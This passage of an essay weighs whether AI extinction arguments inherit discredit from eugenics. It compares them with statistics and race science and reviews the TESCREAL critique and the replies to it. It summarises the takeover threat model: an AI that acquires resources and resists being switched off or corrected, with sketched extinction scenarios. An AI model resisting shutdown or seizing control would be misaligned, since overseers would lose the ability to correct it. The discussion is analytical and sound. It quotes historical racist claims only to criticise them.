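# Whether AI Existential Risk Arguments Resemble Statistics or Race Science in Pedigree

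## The question, the two historical cases and the tests

The AI risk argument holds that very capable artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Some critics trace the argument back to eugenics, the effort to improve a human population by influencing who has children, and say this origin discredits it. Defenders answer that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. They can point to modern statistics, which works even though eugenicists built much of it. Critics can point to race science, which grew from similar prejudices and claimed to establish an inborn ranking of human races, but failed. The question is which of the two the AI risk argument resembles, and whether all of its parts resemble the same one.

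### The argument and its critics

The argument is that companies are trying to build AI systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system pursues what its makers intend. Whatever goal it pursued instead, acquiring resources and preventing people from switching it off or correcting it would usually help. A sufficiently capable system might succeed at both, and people might then permanently lose control or die out.

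Two of its best-known proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who began writing on existential risk around 2000. Academics in other fields make the argument too, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who defended it in 2016 in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They recalled that the physicist Lord Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason to distrust confident denials, but it is not evidence that AI is a similar case.

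Hostile accounts often describe the mechanism fairly. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* explains that the feared system would not need to hate people, only to have a use for the matter they are made of. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. The article belongs to a series whose title summarizes the charge, "Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century: New Names, Old Ideas". The computer scientist Timnit Gebru put it more bluntly in 2022, in a remark TerraDaily later reported: "Longtermism is eugenics under a different name." Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. It is one of seven movements that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group together as TESCREAL.

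No one seems to have published a comparison of the AI risk argument with both statistics and race science. The closest work is a course text, MOGU Lab's *The Ethics of Machine Learning*, which presents skull measurement and the founders of statistics alongside machine learning and has students look for shared habits. It is about how people build and use models. The comparison here is therefore this report's own, and neither critics nor defenders of the AI risk argument have agreed to its terms.

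### How eugenicists built statistics

Francis Galton, a British naturalist and half-cousin of Charles Darwin, gave eugenics its name in 1883 and came up with correlation in the same decade. Mao (2026), in *How statistical is eugenics?*, retraces the steps. Galton tabulated the heights of more than 900 grown children against the average height of each child's two parents. Tall parents had tall children, though less tall, and the slope of the line through the data was about two-thirds: parents three inches above the mean had children about two inches above it. Galton called this regression. Karl Pearson, Galton's protégé, worked up the mathematics. For n pairs of measurements x and y, with means x̄ and ȳ and standard deviations s_x and s_y, the correlation coefficient is

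r = (1/n) Σ [(xᵢ − x̄)/s_x] × [(yᵢ − ȳ)/s_y]

The correlation coefficient r ranges from −1 to 1 and is near zero when knowing that x is high doesn't help, on average, to predict whether y will be high or low. The regression line for predicting y from x has slope r × s_y/s_x.

Pearson openly used correlation to argue for eugenics. Clayton (2024), in *The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics*, describes a 1904 paper in which Pearson compared thousands of pairs of siblings. Teachers' ratings of the children's mental traits correlated between siblings about as strongly as height or eye colour did. Pearson concluded that mental traits are inherited in the same way as physical ones, and that Britain had to change "the relative fertility of the good and the bad stocks". But siblings also share a home, and the coefficient does not separate the effects of inheritance from those of upbringing.

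Ronald Fisher, the third of the founders, did much to develop significance testing, a family of procedures for calculating how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. His 1930 book on natural selection ends with five chapters on human society and eugenics, which admirers long treated as an embarrassing appendix. Mao reports that the historian Alex Aylward later found a 1919 draft showing that Fisher wrote the eugenics first and built the population genetics around it. The toolkit also has other sources. William Gosset, who devised the t-test for comparing averages from small samples, had practical applications in mind, according to UO Biostats' *Statistics and eugenics*. According to an essay in Law & Liberty, there is no sign that Gosset shared the others' views on race.

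The people who argue about this history mostly agree on the facts but disagree about how much of it survives in the statistical tools. Clayton holds that "Statistical tools are never neutral", because the founders wanted an objective-looking number that readers would mistake for proof of a cause. Mao thinks the origin story matters for teaching but that the tools "are not contaminated". Why Evolution Is True's *The ideologues* (2022), a reply to Clayton's earlier Nautilus essay *How Eugenics Shaped Statistics*, called it insane to give up t-tests and similar tools because racists invented them. Clayton's own argument supports the milder view, that the tools are not contaminated, better than it supports his claim that they are never neutral. The main complaint against Pearson and Fisher is that they inferred causes from correlations, and a first-year student can verify that without knowing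 who either man was.

### Why race science failed

Samuel George Morton, a Philadelphia physician who died in 1851, collected hundreds of human skulls and measured their volume by filling them with seed and later with lead shot. He ranked five races by their average skull volume, which he treated as a measure of intelligence. *The fault in his seeds* (Mitchell, 2018) describes how the ranking gave slavery a scientific justification.

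In 1978 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed that Morton had unconsciously packed more seed into Caucasian skulls than into others. Shot is harder to pack, so Morton's switch from seed to shot should have exposed the bias, and in Gould's reconstruction it did: the average measured volume rose by 5.4 cubic inches for African skulls and only 1.8 for Caucasian skulls. Mitchell later found Morton's handwritten seed measurements for some of the same skulls. For these, the increase was 1.9 cubic inches for African skulls and 3.4 for Caucasian skulls. The set contains only five African skulls, so Gould may still be right, but the surviving measurements do not support his suspicion.

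Morton's ranking fails anyway. Kaplan, Pigliucci and Banta (2015), in *Gould on Morton, Redux*, point out that Morton had no defensible way of sorting people into races (he grouped Australian Aboriginals with Africans) and no real sampling method beyond measuring whatever skulls people sent him. An average over such a collection describes only that collection. Even Jason Lewis and colleagues, who defended Morton's measurements against Gould in 2011, accepted (as quoted in Until Darwin, 2011) that human variation is mostly continuous and lies mostly within populations, and that skull capacity largely follows climate.

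The German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann had already shown how little skull measurements could settle. In 1836 he published measurements of 248 skulls, giving capacity as the weight of millet seed each could hold. Mitchell calculated the racial averages, which Tiedemann never did, and they fall in the same order as Morton's, with Caucasians at the top at 39.6 ounces and Africans at the bottom at 37.2. But individual skulls ranged from about 28 to 57 ounces in the first group and from 25 to 54 in the second. Tiedemann focused on this overlap, declared the races equal in intellect and denounced the slave trade. Morton relied on the averages instead, and neither man justified his choice, although their conclusions depended on it.

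The other link in Morton's argument, from skull size to intelligence, failed when tested with the eugenicists' own methods. Alice Lee, who worked with Pearson, devised a way to estimate skull capacity from measurements of living heads and applied it to people whose abilities were known. Lee and Pearson (1901) rank 35 anatomists by estimated capacity. The first eighteen averaged 1,601 cubic centimetres and the rest 1,468, but capable men appeared throughout the list, and J. Kollmann, one of the ablest anthropologists then living, came last. Among 25 teachers at University College London, Pearson's own estimated capacity was 1,452, below the group's average of 1,511. Lee also divided thirty women students into clever, medium and dull, and found no relation between these groups and skull size.

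Those groups were small. Lee, Lewenz and Pearson (1903), in *On the Correlation of the Mental and Physical Characters in Man*, studied about a thousand Cambridge graduates and used an honours degree as the measure of intelligence. It correlated at 0.086 with head length and 0.045 with head breadth. Squaring the larger figure shows that less than one per cent of the variation in this measure was associated with head length. Among 2,005 schoolboys, the correlation between intelligence and head height was 0.016. A critic complained that the measurements must be worthless. Lee and colleagues replied that careless measurement would also have wiped out the strong resemblance between brothers' heads, which appeared in the same data. The study used rough measures of both head and mind and is no guide to what brain scans find today, but it was enough to show that skull size could not support the conclusions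 Morton drew from it.

Lee and Pearson dropped brain size as the measure but still accepted racial hierarchy. They suggested that the brain's folds and connections, rather than its size, might distinguish the races and sexes. According to MacTutor's *Extracts from Alice Lee's papers*, Lee did not oppose Pearson's racial views and seems to have accepted his eugenics as well.

### When an origin counts against a belief

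Rejecting a claim merely because of its source is the genetic fallacy, which Yudkowsky has written an essay about. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, illustrates the fallacy with the suggestion that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had an agonising skin disease. Even if that is true, anyone who wants to reject what Marx wrote about alienation still has to find something wrong with the reasons he gave.

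A belief's origins are still sometimes relevant. If someone chose a belief by flipping a coin, learning this should shake their confidence, because the coin would have landed the same way whether or not the belief was true. Such arguments are called debunking arguments, and they need two premises. The causal premise is that a certain process explains why a person holds the belief. The epistemic premise is that the process does not track the truth, so it would have produced the belief whatever the facts were. If both premises hold, the believer lacks justification. In his survey *Debunking arguments* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Korman finds the same inference, from what explains a belief to how much credit it deserves, in disputes about colour, mathematics, morality and religion.

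The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some irrelevant causes. Einstein, as Kahane observes, might never have taken up physics if he had had more talent for music, but that does not count against relativity. The suspect cause must explain the belief so completely that it leaves no room for good reasons, including reasons the believer found later and now relies on. Gould, for example, gave a specific and plausible account of how bias had entered Morton's data, but it lost its support when more of the data surfaced.

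Even a successful debunking shows only that someone is not entitled to a belief, not that the belief is false, and the opposite belief may be open to the same debunking. Debunking is most effective where people have run out of reasons and rely on intuition, because once the intuition is discredited, they have nothing else to support the belief.

Critics who want to debunk the AI risk argument by pointing to its ancestry must therefore show that eugenic ideas explain why people accept the argument now, and that those people would have accepted it whatever the truth about AI. Evidence of the argument's ancestry partly supports the first claim but not the second.

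### Four tests

Four questions make this usable on a particular claim.

1. Is there a separable method, meaning a procedure that gives the same result to anyone who applies it, whatever their aims?
2. Did outsiders converge on the claim independently, without getting it from one another or from a common source?
3. Does the claim rest on judgments open to bias, and how have those judgments scored against the facts?
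4. Is a contested value part of what the claim asserts?

A yes to either of the first two tests weakens the causal premise, because people can then reach the claim without relying on the suspect origin. The third bears on the epistemic premise. The fourth addresses a different problem, which is that people who share all the evidence may still reasonably reject a claim if it contains a value judgment.

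Correlation does very well on the test of separable method. Two people with the same table of heights get the same coefficient, and Lee used the formula to get a result that was hard to reconcile with the hierarchy its users believed in. The serious objection is that people never use a coefficient on its own. *Who Shall and Shall Not Have a Place in the World?* (Hu, 2025) makes this objection using an 1890s dispute over figures showing that Black prisoners died at higher rates than white prisoners. M. V. Ball, a prison doctor in Philadelphia, blamed poverty and living conditions and asked for comparisons between people of the same class. Frederick Hoffman, a leading statistician, insisted that the differences were "physical and permanent", and expert opinion sided with him. Hu argues that it is too convenient to say that Ball simply had the better method, because data support a hypothesis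 only in combination with background assumptions, and most readers already assumed inborn difference.

Hu is right that people with sound statistics can lose an argument for decades, and that defenders of the discipline tend to omit this. But Ball had named a comparison that anyone could make and that could have proved him wrong, and Hu accepts that the supposed racial traits vanish once the analysis accounts for social conditions. The arithmetic can be separated from its users' aims, but an interpretation of it can be separated from them only to the extent that someone can specify a check like Ball's.

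Correlation does less well on the convergence test. The idea passed from Galton to Pearson to Fisher, all eugenicists, and opponents of eugenics who later used it had adopted it rather than discovered it independently. This hardly matters for a formula that anyone can verify directly, but convergence becomes important for claims that nobody can check that way.

The coefficient also doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, but the conclusions its inventors drew from it depended almost entirely on judgment. Fisher took correlations between the family sizes of mothers and daughters as "unequivocal confirmation" that fertility was hereditary. He guessed that a daughter's wish to copy her mother and her wish to be different would cancel out, and he predicted that society would collapse as the less able outbred the rest. Nearly a century later, that collapse has not happened. The fourth test also separates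 the tool from the programme, because the formula doesn't rank people, while "good stocks" and "bad stocks" are themselves value judgments.

Skull ranking gives a more mixed result than its reputation suggests. The measuring was separable: when Lewis and colleagues remeasured 308 of Morton's skulls, only seven differed significantly from his figures, according to press coverage that Kaplan and colleagues quote. The ranking was not separable, because it depended on which skulls were assigned to which race and on whether one compared averages or ranges. Skull ranking also fails the convergence test. Many naturalists of the time agreed with Morton, but Mitchell shows that they shared the assumptions that made brain size seem to explain behaviour, so their agreement had a common source. Tiedemann, who did not share Morton's view that races were fixed and ranked, got similar measurements and reached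 the opposite conclusion.

The case is worse on the third test. Morton's estimates of each race's intelligence came largely from travellers' reports and personal opinion. They favoured the English, "inferior to no one of the Caucasian families in intellectual endowments", over the Irish of the south-west with their "wild look and manner". Morton's father came from a family of English colonists in Ireland. Linking those estimates to the skulls required assuming that skull size tracks intelligence, but Lee found a correlation close to zero between skull size and attainments in living people.

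The fourth test is whether the claim itself contains a value judgment. Morton ranked peoples as superior and inferior, and he ended a book on Egyptian skulls by remarking that Black people had been servants and slaves in antiquity, as they were in 1844. He seemed to think his measurements bore on whether they should be, though they did not. Tiedemann's opposition to slavery was also a value judgment, and different averages would not have been a reason to abandon it.

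## The case that AI risk thinking resembles race science

Gebru and Torres made the fullest version of the case in "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They ask why so many organizations take it for granted that AGI should exist, even though the people building it can't agree on what it is. They argue that both the goal of building AGI and the fear of it come from a family of ideologies that grew out of eugenics. Other researchers still build on the paper. *Whose Safety?* (2026), for example, argues that the movement's picture of humanity leaves out Black and marginalized people.

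### From selective breeding to AGI

Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarizes the argument, which starts with two waves of eugenics. The first ran from Galton to the 1970s and sought to encourage people with supposedly desirable traits to have children and prevent the "unfit" from having any. California forcibly sterilized people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used its programme as a template, according to *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, Globaia's guide to the paper. The second wave began in the 1990s, once genetic engineering had made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. Its advocates say they have nothing to do with the old prejudices, but Gebru and Torres doubt this.

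Transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to exceed their biological limits, connects the waves of eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, an early champion of transhumanism, was president of the British Eugenics Society. Torres explained the step from eugenics to transhumanism at a public event with Gebru, which Truthdig transcribed as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. Someone who believes that breeding or technology can produce the best possible human may see no reason to stop short of creating a superior species. AGI is one way to create such a successor. Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007, wanted what he called "transhuman AGI", and Gebru said that reading his work persuaded her that the link to eugenics was direct.

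On this account, the other six movements are variations on transhumanism or additions to it. Extropianism, organized from 1988, was a free-market version whose followers expected intelligence and order to expand without limit. Singularitarians expect a self-improving AI to set off runaway growth in intelligence. The goal of cosmism, in Goertzel's version, is for the resulting minds to spread through space and re-engineer it. Rationalism formed around LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky founded to train people to reason better, and effective altruists use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Longtermists apply that calculation to the whole future. Bostrom has estimated that the reachable universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people, so by this calculation a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs almost anything one could do for people now alive.

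The same people and funders recur throughout. Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and helped found longtermism, and his Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The billionaire Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's research institute, was an early investor in DeepMind, and joined Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others in pledging $1 billion to OpenAI. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, and $500 million of that came from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist.

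In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres argues that the profit motive explains why Google and Microsoft later put billions into AGI, but at most half of why the leading AI companies exist. The rest of Torres's explanation is that their founders had absorbed the idea that superintelligence would bring either utopia or, by default, extinction. The paper calls these two outcomes "two sides of the same coin", since both make AGI the most important event in history and give believers a reason to be the ones who control it.

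AI risk thinking most resembles race science in how its proponents may have come to agree. If the people who warn about AI share a worldview, websites, conferences and a handful of funders, their agreement adds as little evidence as that of the naturalists who shared Morton's assumptions. Torres, who spent about ten years in the movement, remembers conversations about how to get prominent AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to take superintelligence seriously. Both eventually did. Gebru accepts that neither belonged to the TESCREAL bundle and attributes their change of mind to contact with people who did. All of this would count just as much against the movement if its intellectual ancestry were benign.

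But people inside the bundle disagree about the danger. By Torres's own account, "doomers" such as Yudkowsky and "accelerationists", who want to build AGI as fast as possible, have much the same utopia in mind and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Yudkowsky thinks this is close to certain, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile, thinks it very unlikely. A shared ideology can explain why both men think AGI matters so much, but not why only Yudkowsky expects it to kill everyone, which is what a debunking of the AI risk argument has to explain.

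### Descent, attitudes and results

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarizes the paper in two sentences. The summary makes three causally linked claims: that the values behind the pursuit of AGI have their roots in Anglo-American eugenics, that "as a result" many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement, and that these attitudes lead to systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power.

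Any of these claims could be true without the others. Transhumanism could descend from eugenics and have shed its prejudices. A transhumanist could have picked up prejudices elsewhere, for instance from *The Bell Curve*, the 1994 bestseller by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray about intelligence, class and race. Haste and cost-cutting would be enough to explain two of the paper's examples of harmful results. One is Galactica, a system that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarize papers and solve mathematical problems. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because it was producing authoritative-sounding nonsense. The other is the treatment of Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters.

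The three claims also differ in what they would imply about whether AI is dangerous. Descent from race science would imply nothing by itself. Prejudiced attitudes would matter only if a premise of the argument depended on them, most likely the assumption that minds can be ranked and that higher minds naturally dominate lower ones. Otherwise, a prejudiced person's argument about AI could still be correct. Harmful results bear on the question directly, but they are a reason to worry about AI. If companies release systems that nobody knows how to test, and talk of "safety" helps them avoid accountability, one should expect more powerful systems to cause more accidents.

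Critics say the ideology undermines the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of work on AI risk, according to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), which sets out each camp's objections to the other. A movement can lose one kind of legitimacy without losing the other. If its leading members think some races are born less intelligent, it has a poor claim to decide what future humanity should have, and that is reason enough to keep money and power away from it, but its estimate of what an AI system might do could still be correct.

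### The evidence on present attitudes

Most of the evidence comes from Torres's Truthdig essay, *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student in London, wrote to the Extropians' mailing list that he liked the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and thought it was true. He added that he didn't dislike Black people and didn't think it fair to treat them badly. He argued that most people would hear the sentence as hatred, and illustrated this with another sentence containing a racial slur.

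Bostrom published the email himself in January 2023, with an apology, after hearing that somebody was searching the list's archive. He repudiated the email and called its use of the slur "repulsive". He wrote that whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups was not his area of expertise, and that he would leave the debate to people with "more relevant knowledge". His colleague Anders Sandberg said that the email did not represent Bostrom's views or behaviour as he had known them over 25 years, and that it had become "significantly more offensive in the current cultural context". People who had been students in the 1990s replied that it would have been shocking then too.

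Torres concludes that Bostrom probably still believes what he wrote in 1996. Bostrom's apology doesn't prove this, since someone with no settled view on the genetics could have written the same words. But if Bostrom had come to think the claim was false, the apology was an obvious opportunity to say so, and he didn't.

Torres regards the email as background to what Bostrom published later. Bostrom's 2002 paper, one of the founding papers on existential risk, lists "dysgenic pressures" among the threats to humanity. He observed that in some places intellectual achievement seemed to go with having fewer children, and that over a long period people might evolve into "a less brainy but more fertile species". Fisher had the same worry in 1930. Bostrom then played it down, noting that IQ scores had been rising and that evolution is too slow to matter before other developments overtake it. Still,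 he and Sandberg repeated the point about fertility in 2017, citing papers from the 1970s and 1980s. One of these compares the vocabulary scores of Black and white Americans and criticizes earlier studies for leaving out nonwhite people, which it gives as part of the reason they found no dysgenic trend.

So a founding document of the field included a eugenic fear, "dysgenic pressures", on the same list as AI. This is the closest thing to direct inheritance in Torres's evidence, and it shows what kind of ideas were associated with existential risk in 2002. But the entries on the list don't depend on one another, so removing "dysgenic pressures" would leave the reasons for worrying about AI as good or as bad as before.

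The rationalists' interest in "human biodiversity" is a separate matter. The phrase is a euphemism for the view that human groups differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. Scott Alexander, probably the most widely read rationalist blogger, wrote in a leaked email that it was "probably partially correct" and asked the recipient never to tell anyone. In public, he has argued that less educated people are having more children than more educated people and that this lowers genetic intelligence, but so slowly that it probably won't be "apocalyptic". Torres does not include a reply from Alexander about the email. The request for secrecy is itself troubling, because it suggests that public statements may be a poor guide to how common such views are.

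The rest of the evidence varies in quality. Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu used figures from *The Bell Curve* to link IQ with poverty and crime. Several leading longtermists appeared on Sam Harris's podcast after Harris had defended Murray there, which is weak evidence of what they believe. Torres also cites a 2019 post in which Yudkowsky worried about falling IQ scores in Norway but ruled out the eugenicists' explanation, pointing out that the fall occurred within families and therefore wasn't "due to immigration or dysgenic reproduction". Torres acknowledges that the ten-part eugenics programme Yudkowsky designed in 2012, at somebody's request, was a fictional exercise.

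Transhumanists have long had an official answer. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, most of which Bostrom wrote, condemns the coercion of the old eugenics programmes and says that transhumanists "strongly reject the racialist and classist assumptions" behind them. Some Extropian list members objected to the racist messages at the time. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* complains more generally that the TESCREAL label attributes the worst views of any member to everybody. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the issue of First Monday in which the paper appeared, told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had criticized papers in the issue for generalizing too much about people. He thought the reviewers were wrong, and the editors arranged a "supportive peer review process" in which the contributors reviewed one another.

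Torres says that not every longtermist or effective altruist holds these views, and claims only that some of the most influential have expressed, promoted or at least tolerated them. The quotations support this claim. They can't show how common the views are, because Torres looked for bad examples. They also don't show whether people who fear AI hold such views more often than AI researchers who think the fear is silly. Without that comparison, there is no sign that the prejudice is related to the fear.

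### Reading extinction through the ideology

Torres's argument about the extinction claim itself starts from a distinction between two meanings of "existential risk", drawn in the 2023 Truthdig essay on whether AGI threatens the species. Most people take the phrase to mean that everybody might die, which Torres calls the colloquial sense. In the canonical sense, which comes from Bostrom and other longtermists, it covers anything that would stop humanity from fulfilling its long-term potential, which they imagine as posthumans colonizing space and running enormous computers full of happy digital people. By that standard, people could live contentedly on Earth for a million years and still have suffered an existential catastrophe.

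Torres told Hendrix that longtermists also use "humanity" in an unusual sense, which includes posthuman descendants. By that definition, *Homo sapiens* could disappear within a decade and be replaced by its successors without "human extinction" having occurred. Torres says that people who look forward to this favour human extinction in the ordinary sense.

This is a fair warning about what some advocates want, and it helps explain some of their priorities. When someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he said that enough people should survive to form "a viable reproductive population", because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Few people concerned mainly with those now living would set the limit there.

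The distinction weakens the AI risk argument less, because an AI system that killed everyone would be a catastrophe in both senses. Excluding future space colonies reduces the number of lives at stake from 10⁵⁸ to about eight billion, which is still enough to matter. Torres accepts this, and writes that "of course" people should care if AGI could wipe them out.

Torres's objections to the claim that a superintelligence could kill everyone do not involve ideology. One is that nobody has described a believable way for it to happen. Bostrom has imagined microscopic factories that spread unnoticed across the globe and then release nerve gas everywhere at once. Yudkowsky has suggested airborne artificial bacteria that get into everybody's bloodstream and kill on a timer. If defenders reply that a superintelligence would find methods beyond human understanding, Torres says they are appealing to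 magic, which could equally leave everyone unharmed.

That objection works against the particular stories, but Torres leaves out the possibilities in between. A very capable system could use engineered diseases, existing weapons or other things people already understand, and use them better than people do. The objection is much stronger against claims of extinction than against claims of disaster in general. Torres cites an estimate that three billion people would survive a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which suggests how hard it would be to kill everyone. The stories don't give enough support for the step from a terrible catastrophe to human extinction.

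Torres also objects to multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a mugger threatens to torture trillions of people in a parallel universe unless you hand over five dollars. Since you can't be quite certain that he is lying, this reasoning implies that you should pay. Some advocates have reasoned this way. Gebru remembers someone telling her, more than ten years before the 2023 event, that even a minute chance of a hostile superintelligence made stopping it the most important task in the world. But according to Globaia, some leading figures put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 16 to 20 per cent or more, which is about the risk in one round of Russian roulette. A risk that high would be cause for worry without this kind of reasoning. These estimates may be far too high, but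 showing that would require examining how people arrived at them.

### Why Gebru and Torres think AGI unsafe

Gebru and Torres still think that trying to build AGI is inherently unsafe, but their reason doesn't require the system to be superhuman or to have goals of its own. Engineers test a product against the job it is meant to do, in the conditions where people will use it. A system meant to do any task in any circumstances has no such job, so nobody can design tests to show what it should and should not be used for. Gebru and Torres recommend building "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. Jenna Burrell, the other editor of the First Monday issue, gave Hendrix the example of a system that only diagnoses disease, which its makers have a much better chance of understanding and controlling.

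Some of the people they criticize have reached a similar position. Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and others argue in *Science* that governance should address "AI systems that cannot be safely tested". Gebru called it "very unfortunate" that Bengio had come to worry about extinction.

Gebru and Torres hold that talk of extinction lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while escaping blame for the harm they already cause. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "wishful worries" for imagined threats that overshadow present problems and justify leaving AGI in a few hands. There is some evidence that worry about extinction crowds out other concerns. When an interviewer asked the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about harms such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease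 to even matter". His answer is a poor reason to ignore surveillance, which is happening now. But the warnings about extinction may be true even if they are convenient for companies.

Another difference is that Gebru and Torres don't want AGI at all. Torres says even the most extreme doomers want it eventually, once somebody has worked out how to make it safe, because they expect it to bring immortality and space colonization. If companies took Gebru and Torres's advice and built only narrow, testable tools, nobody would build the kind of system Yudkowsky fears.

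## The case that the arguments stand apart from their origins

### A dispute about facts

Defenders of AI risk research reply that studying where the worry came from can't show how likely AI is to cause extinction. Brennan illustrates this with climate change in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk. The longtermist philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that climate change will cause human extinction. Brennan thinks that anyone who accepts this figure and cares about the whole future should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for one because they believe other threats, AI above all, are more likely to kill everyone. If they changed their minds about that, the same philosophy would lead them to work on climate change. Brennan concludes that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about "factual matters".

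Brennan adds that effective altruists often accept the worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. Brennan gives no figures for this, but Torres is one example. In passages Brennan quotes, Torres writes that if technology keeps advancing at the current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". So a person can give up the whole bundle and still expect technology to end in disaster. But Torres spent years inside the movement, so the example doesn't show that someone can reach the worry without first holding the worldview.

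Torres's definitions make it hard to tell who counts as a TESCREAList. Torres's 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, first defines the term as someone who endorses "most or all" of the bundled ideologies, and later as anyone linked to more than one of them. Under the second definition, an effective altruist who becomes a longtermist is a TESCREAList, whatever they think of transhumanism. Torres has since said that effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals don't count. That exemption doesn't cover the person Brennan has in mind, who worries about AI and has no wish to become posthuman.

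Brennan does think the label gets something right. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon get very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant would similarly notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common.

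This concession weakens Brennan's main argument. The wish to spread across the stars is a value, but the other assumptions are beliefs about the world, and people who hold them will probably think an AI catastrophe more likely. Brennan's statement that "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it" is roughly true of what people do once they have estimated the risk, but the worldview may have helped produce the estimate. Brennan ends the essay with a different claim, that the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. The two claims are compatible if values determine what kind of future to aim for and facts determine which dangers deserve attention now, which is the only part the AI risk argument depends on.

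### One bundle or several movements

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, object to the acronym TESCREAL from the left. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they share some of the critics' objections to the ideologies and "certainly" to the elites who promote them. But they say that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing the critics ignore, and that treating them as one toxic bundle pushed by a Silicon Valley cabal is conspiracy thinking. They fear that condemning everything at once discourages people from thinking about the future just when they need to. They were still arguing against the acronym in July 2025, on the podcast Bungacast.

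"Conspiracy" is the wrong word for what Gebru and Torres describe. A conspiracy theory alleges secret coordination, while most of their evidence consists of shared offices, published books and donations that journalists have reported. Hughes and Sennesh make a stronger point about political variety. If both socialists and libertarians can be transhumanists, then wanting to improve human biology doesn't commit anyone to the eugenicists' ranking of people. This is a defence of transhumanism, though, and someone could accept it and still think AI poses no risk of extinction.

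The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes the charge of genetic fallacy directly in *Against TESCREALISM* (2023). The post argues that a critic can group any idea with bad ones. For example, someone who disliked democracy but had no good objection to it could invent "Demotism", a category covering every ideology based on rule by the people, including fascism and communism, and then blame democracy for their victims. The post also argues that the political philosopher John Rawls's support for eugenics is no reason to discard all his ideas, and that a donation from Peter Thiel to the Red Cross would not make everyone there bad.

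*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines the origins of the critics' own arguments. It traces Gebru and Torres's talk of a techno-utopian religion to theological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century, including debates about postmillennialism, the belief that Christ will return after a golden age on Earth. If a dubious pedigree were enough to discredit an argument, critics of AI risk research would also have to defend the pedigree of their own arguments.

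These comparisons are a good answer to guilt by association. But Gebru and Torres also claim that one movement grew out of another. The blogger's weaker reply to this is that effective altruism goes back to William MacAskill, Ord and Peter Singer, none of whom is a eugenicist. Torres would dispute this in Singer's case, having told Truthdig's audience that Singer's book *Should the Baby Live?* endorsed infanticide for some disabled babies. Even if the blogger is right about all three men, the reply defends only effective altruism. The AI risk argument owes much more to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who both took part in the Extropian movement.

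The blogger also responds to a journalist, Dave Troy, who had written that no empirical evidence supports the fear of extinction. The blogger replies that nobody has a superintelligent AI to observe, and that nearly any goal would lead such a system to wipe out humanity because of instrumental convergence, the idea that resources and survival help with almost any goal. That idea gives a reason to expect conflict with people, but it doesn't show that killing them would usually be the best means, or that a trained system would pursue its goals so single-mindedly. The lack of direct evidence is excusable because nobody can produce an example of extinction in advance, but the argument still needs other support.

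### The argument from statistics

None of these writers compares AI risk with statistics, but the comparison would serve them better than democracy or the Red Cross, because the link between statistics and eugenics is beyond dispute. The argument would go like this:

1. Eugenicists built much of modern statistics, partly to promote eugenics.
2. People are nevertheless justified in using correlation, t-tests and similar tools.
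3. They are justified because anyone can check these tools without trusting the people who devised them.
4. So eugenic origins don't discredit an idea that people can check in this way.
5. People can check the AI risk argument in this way.
6. So eugenic origins, if it has them, don't discredit the AI risk argument.

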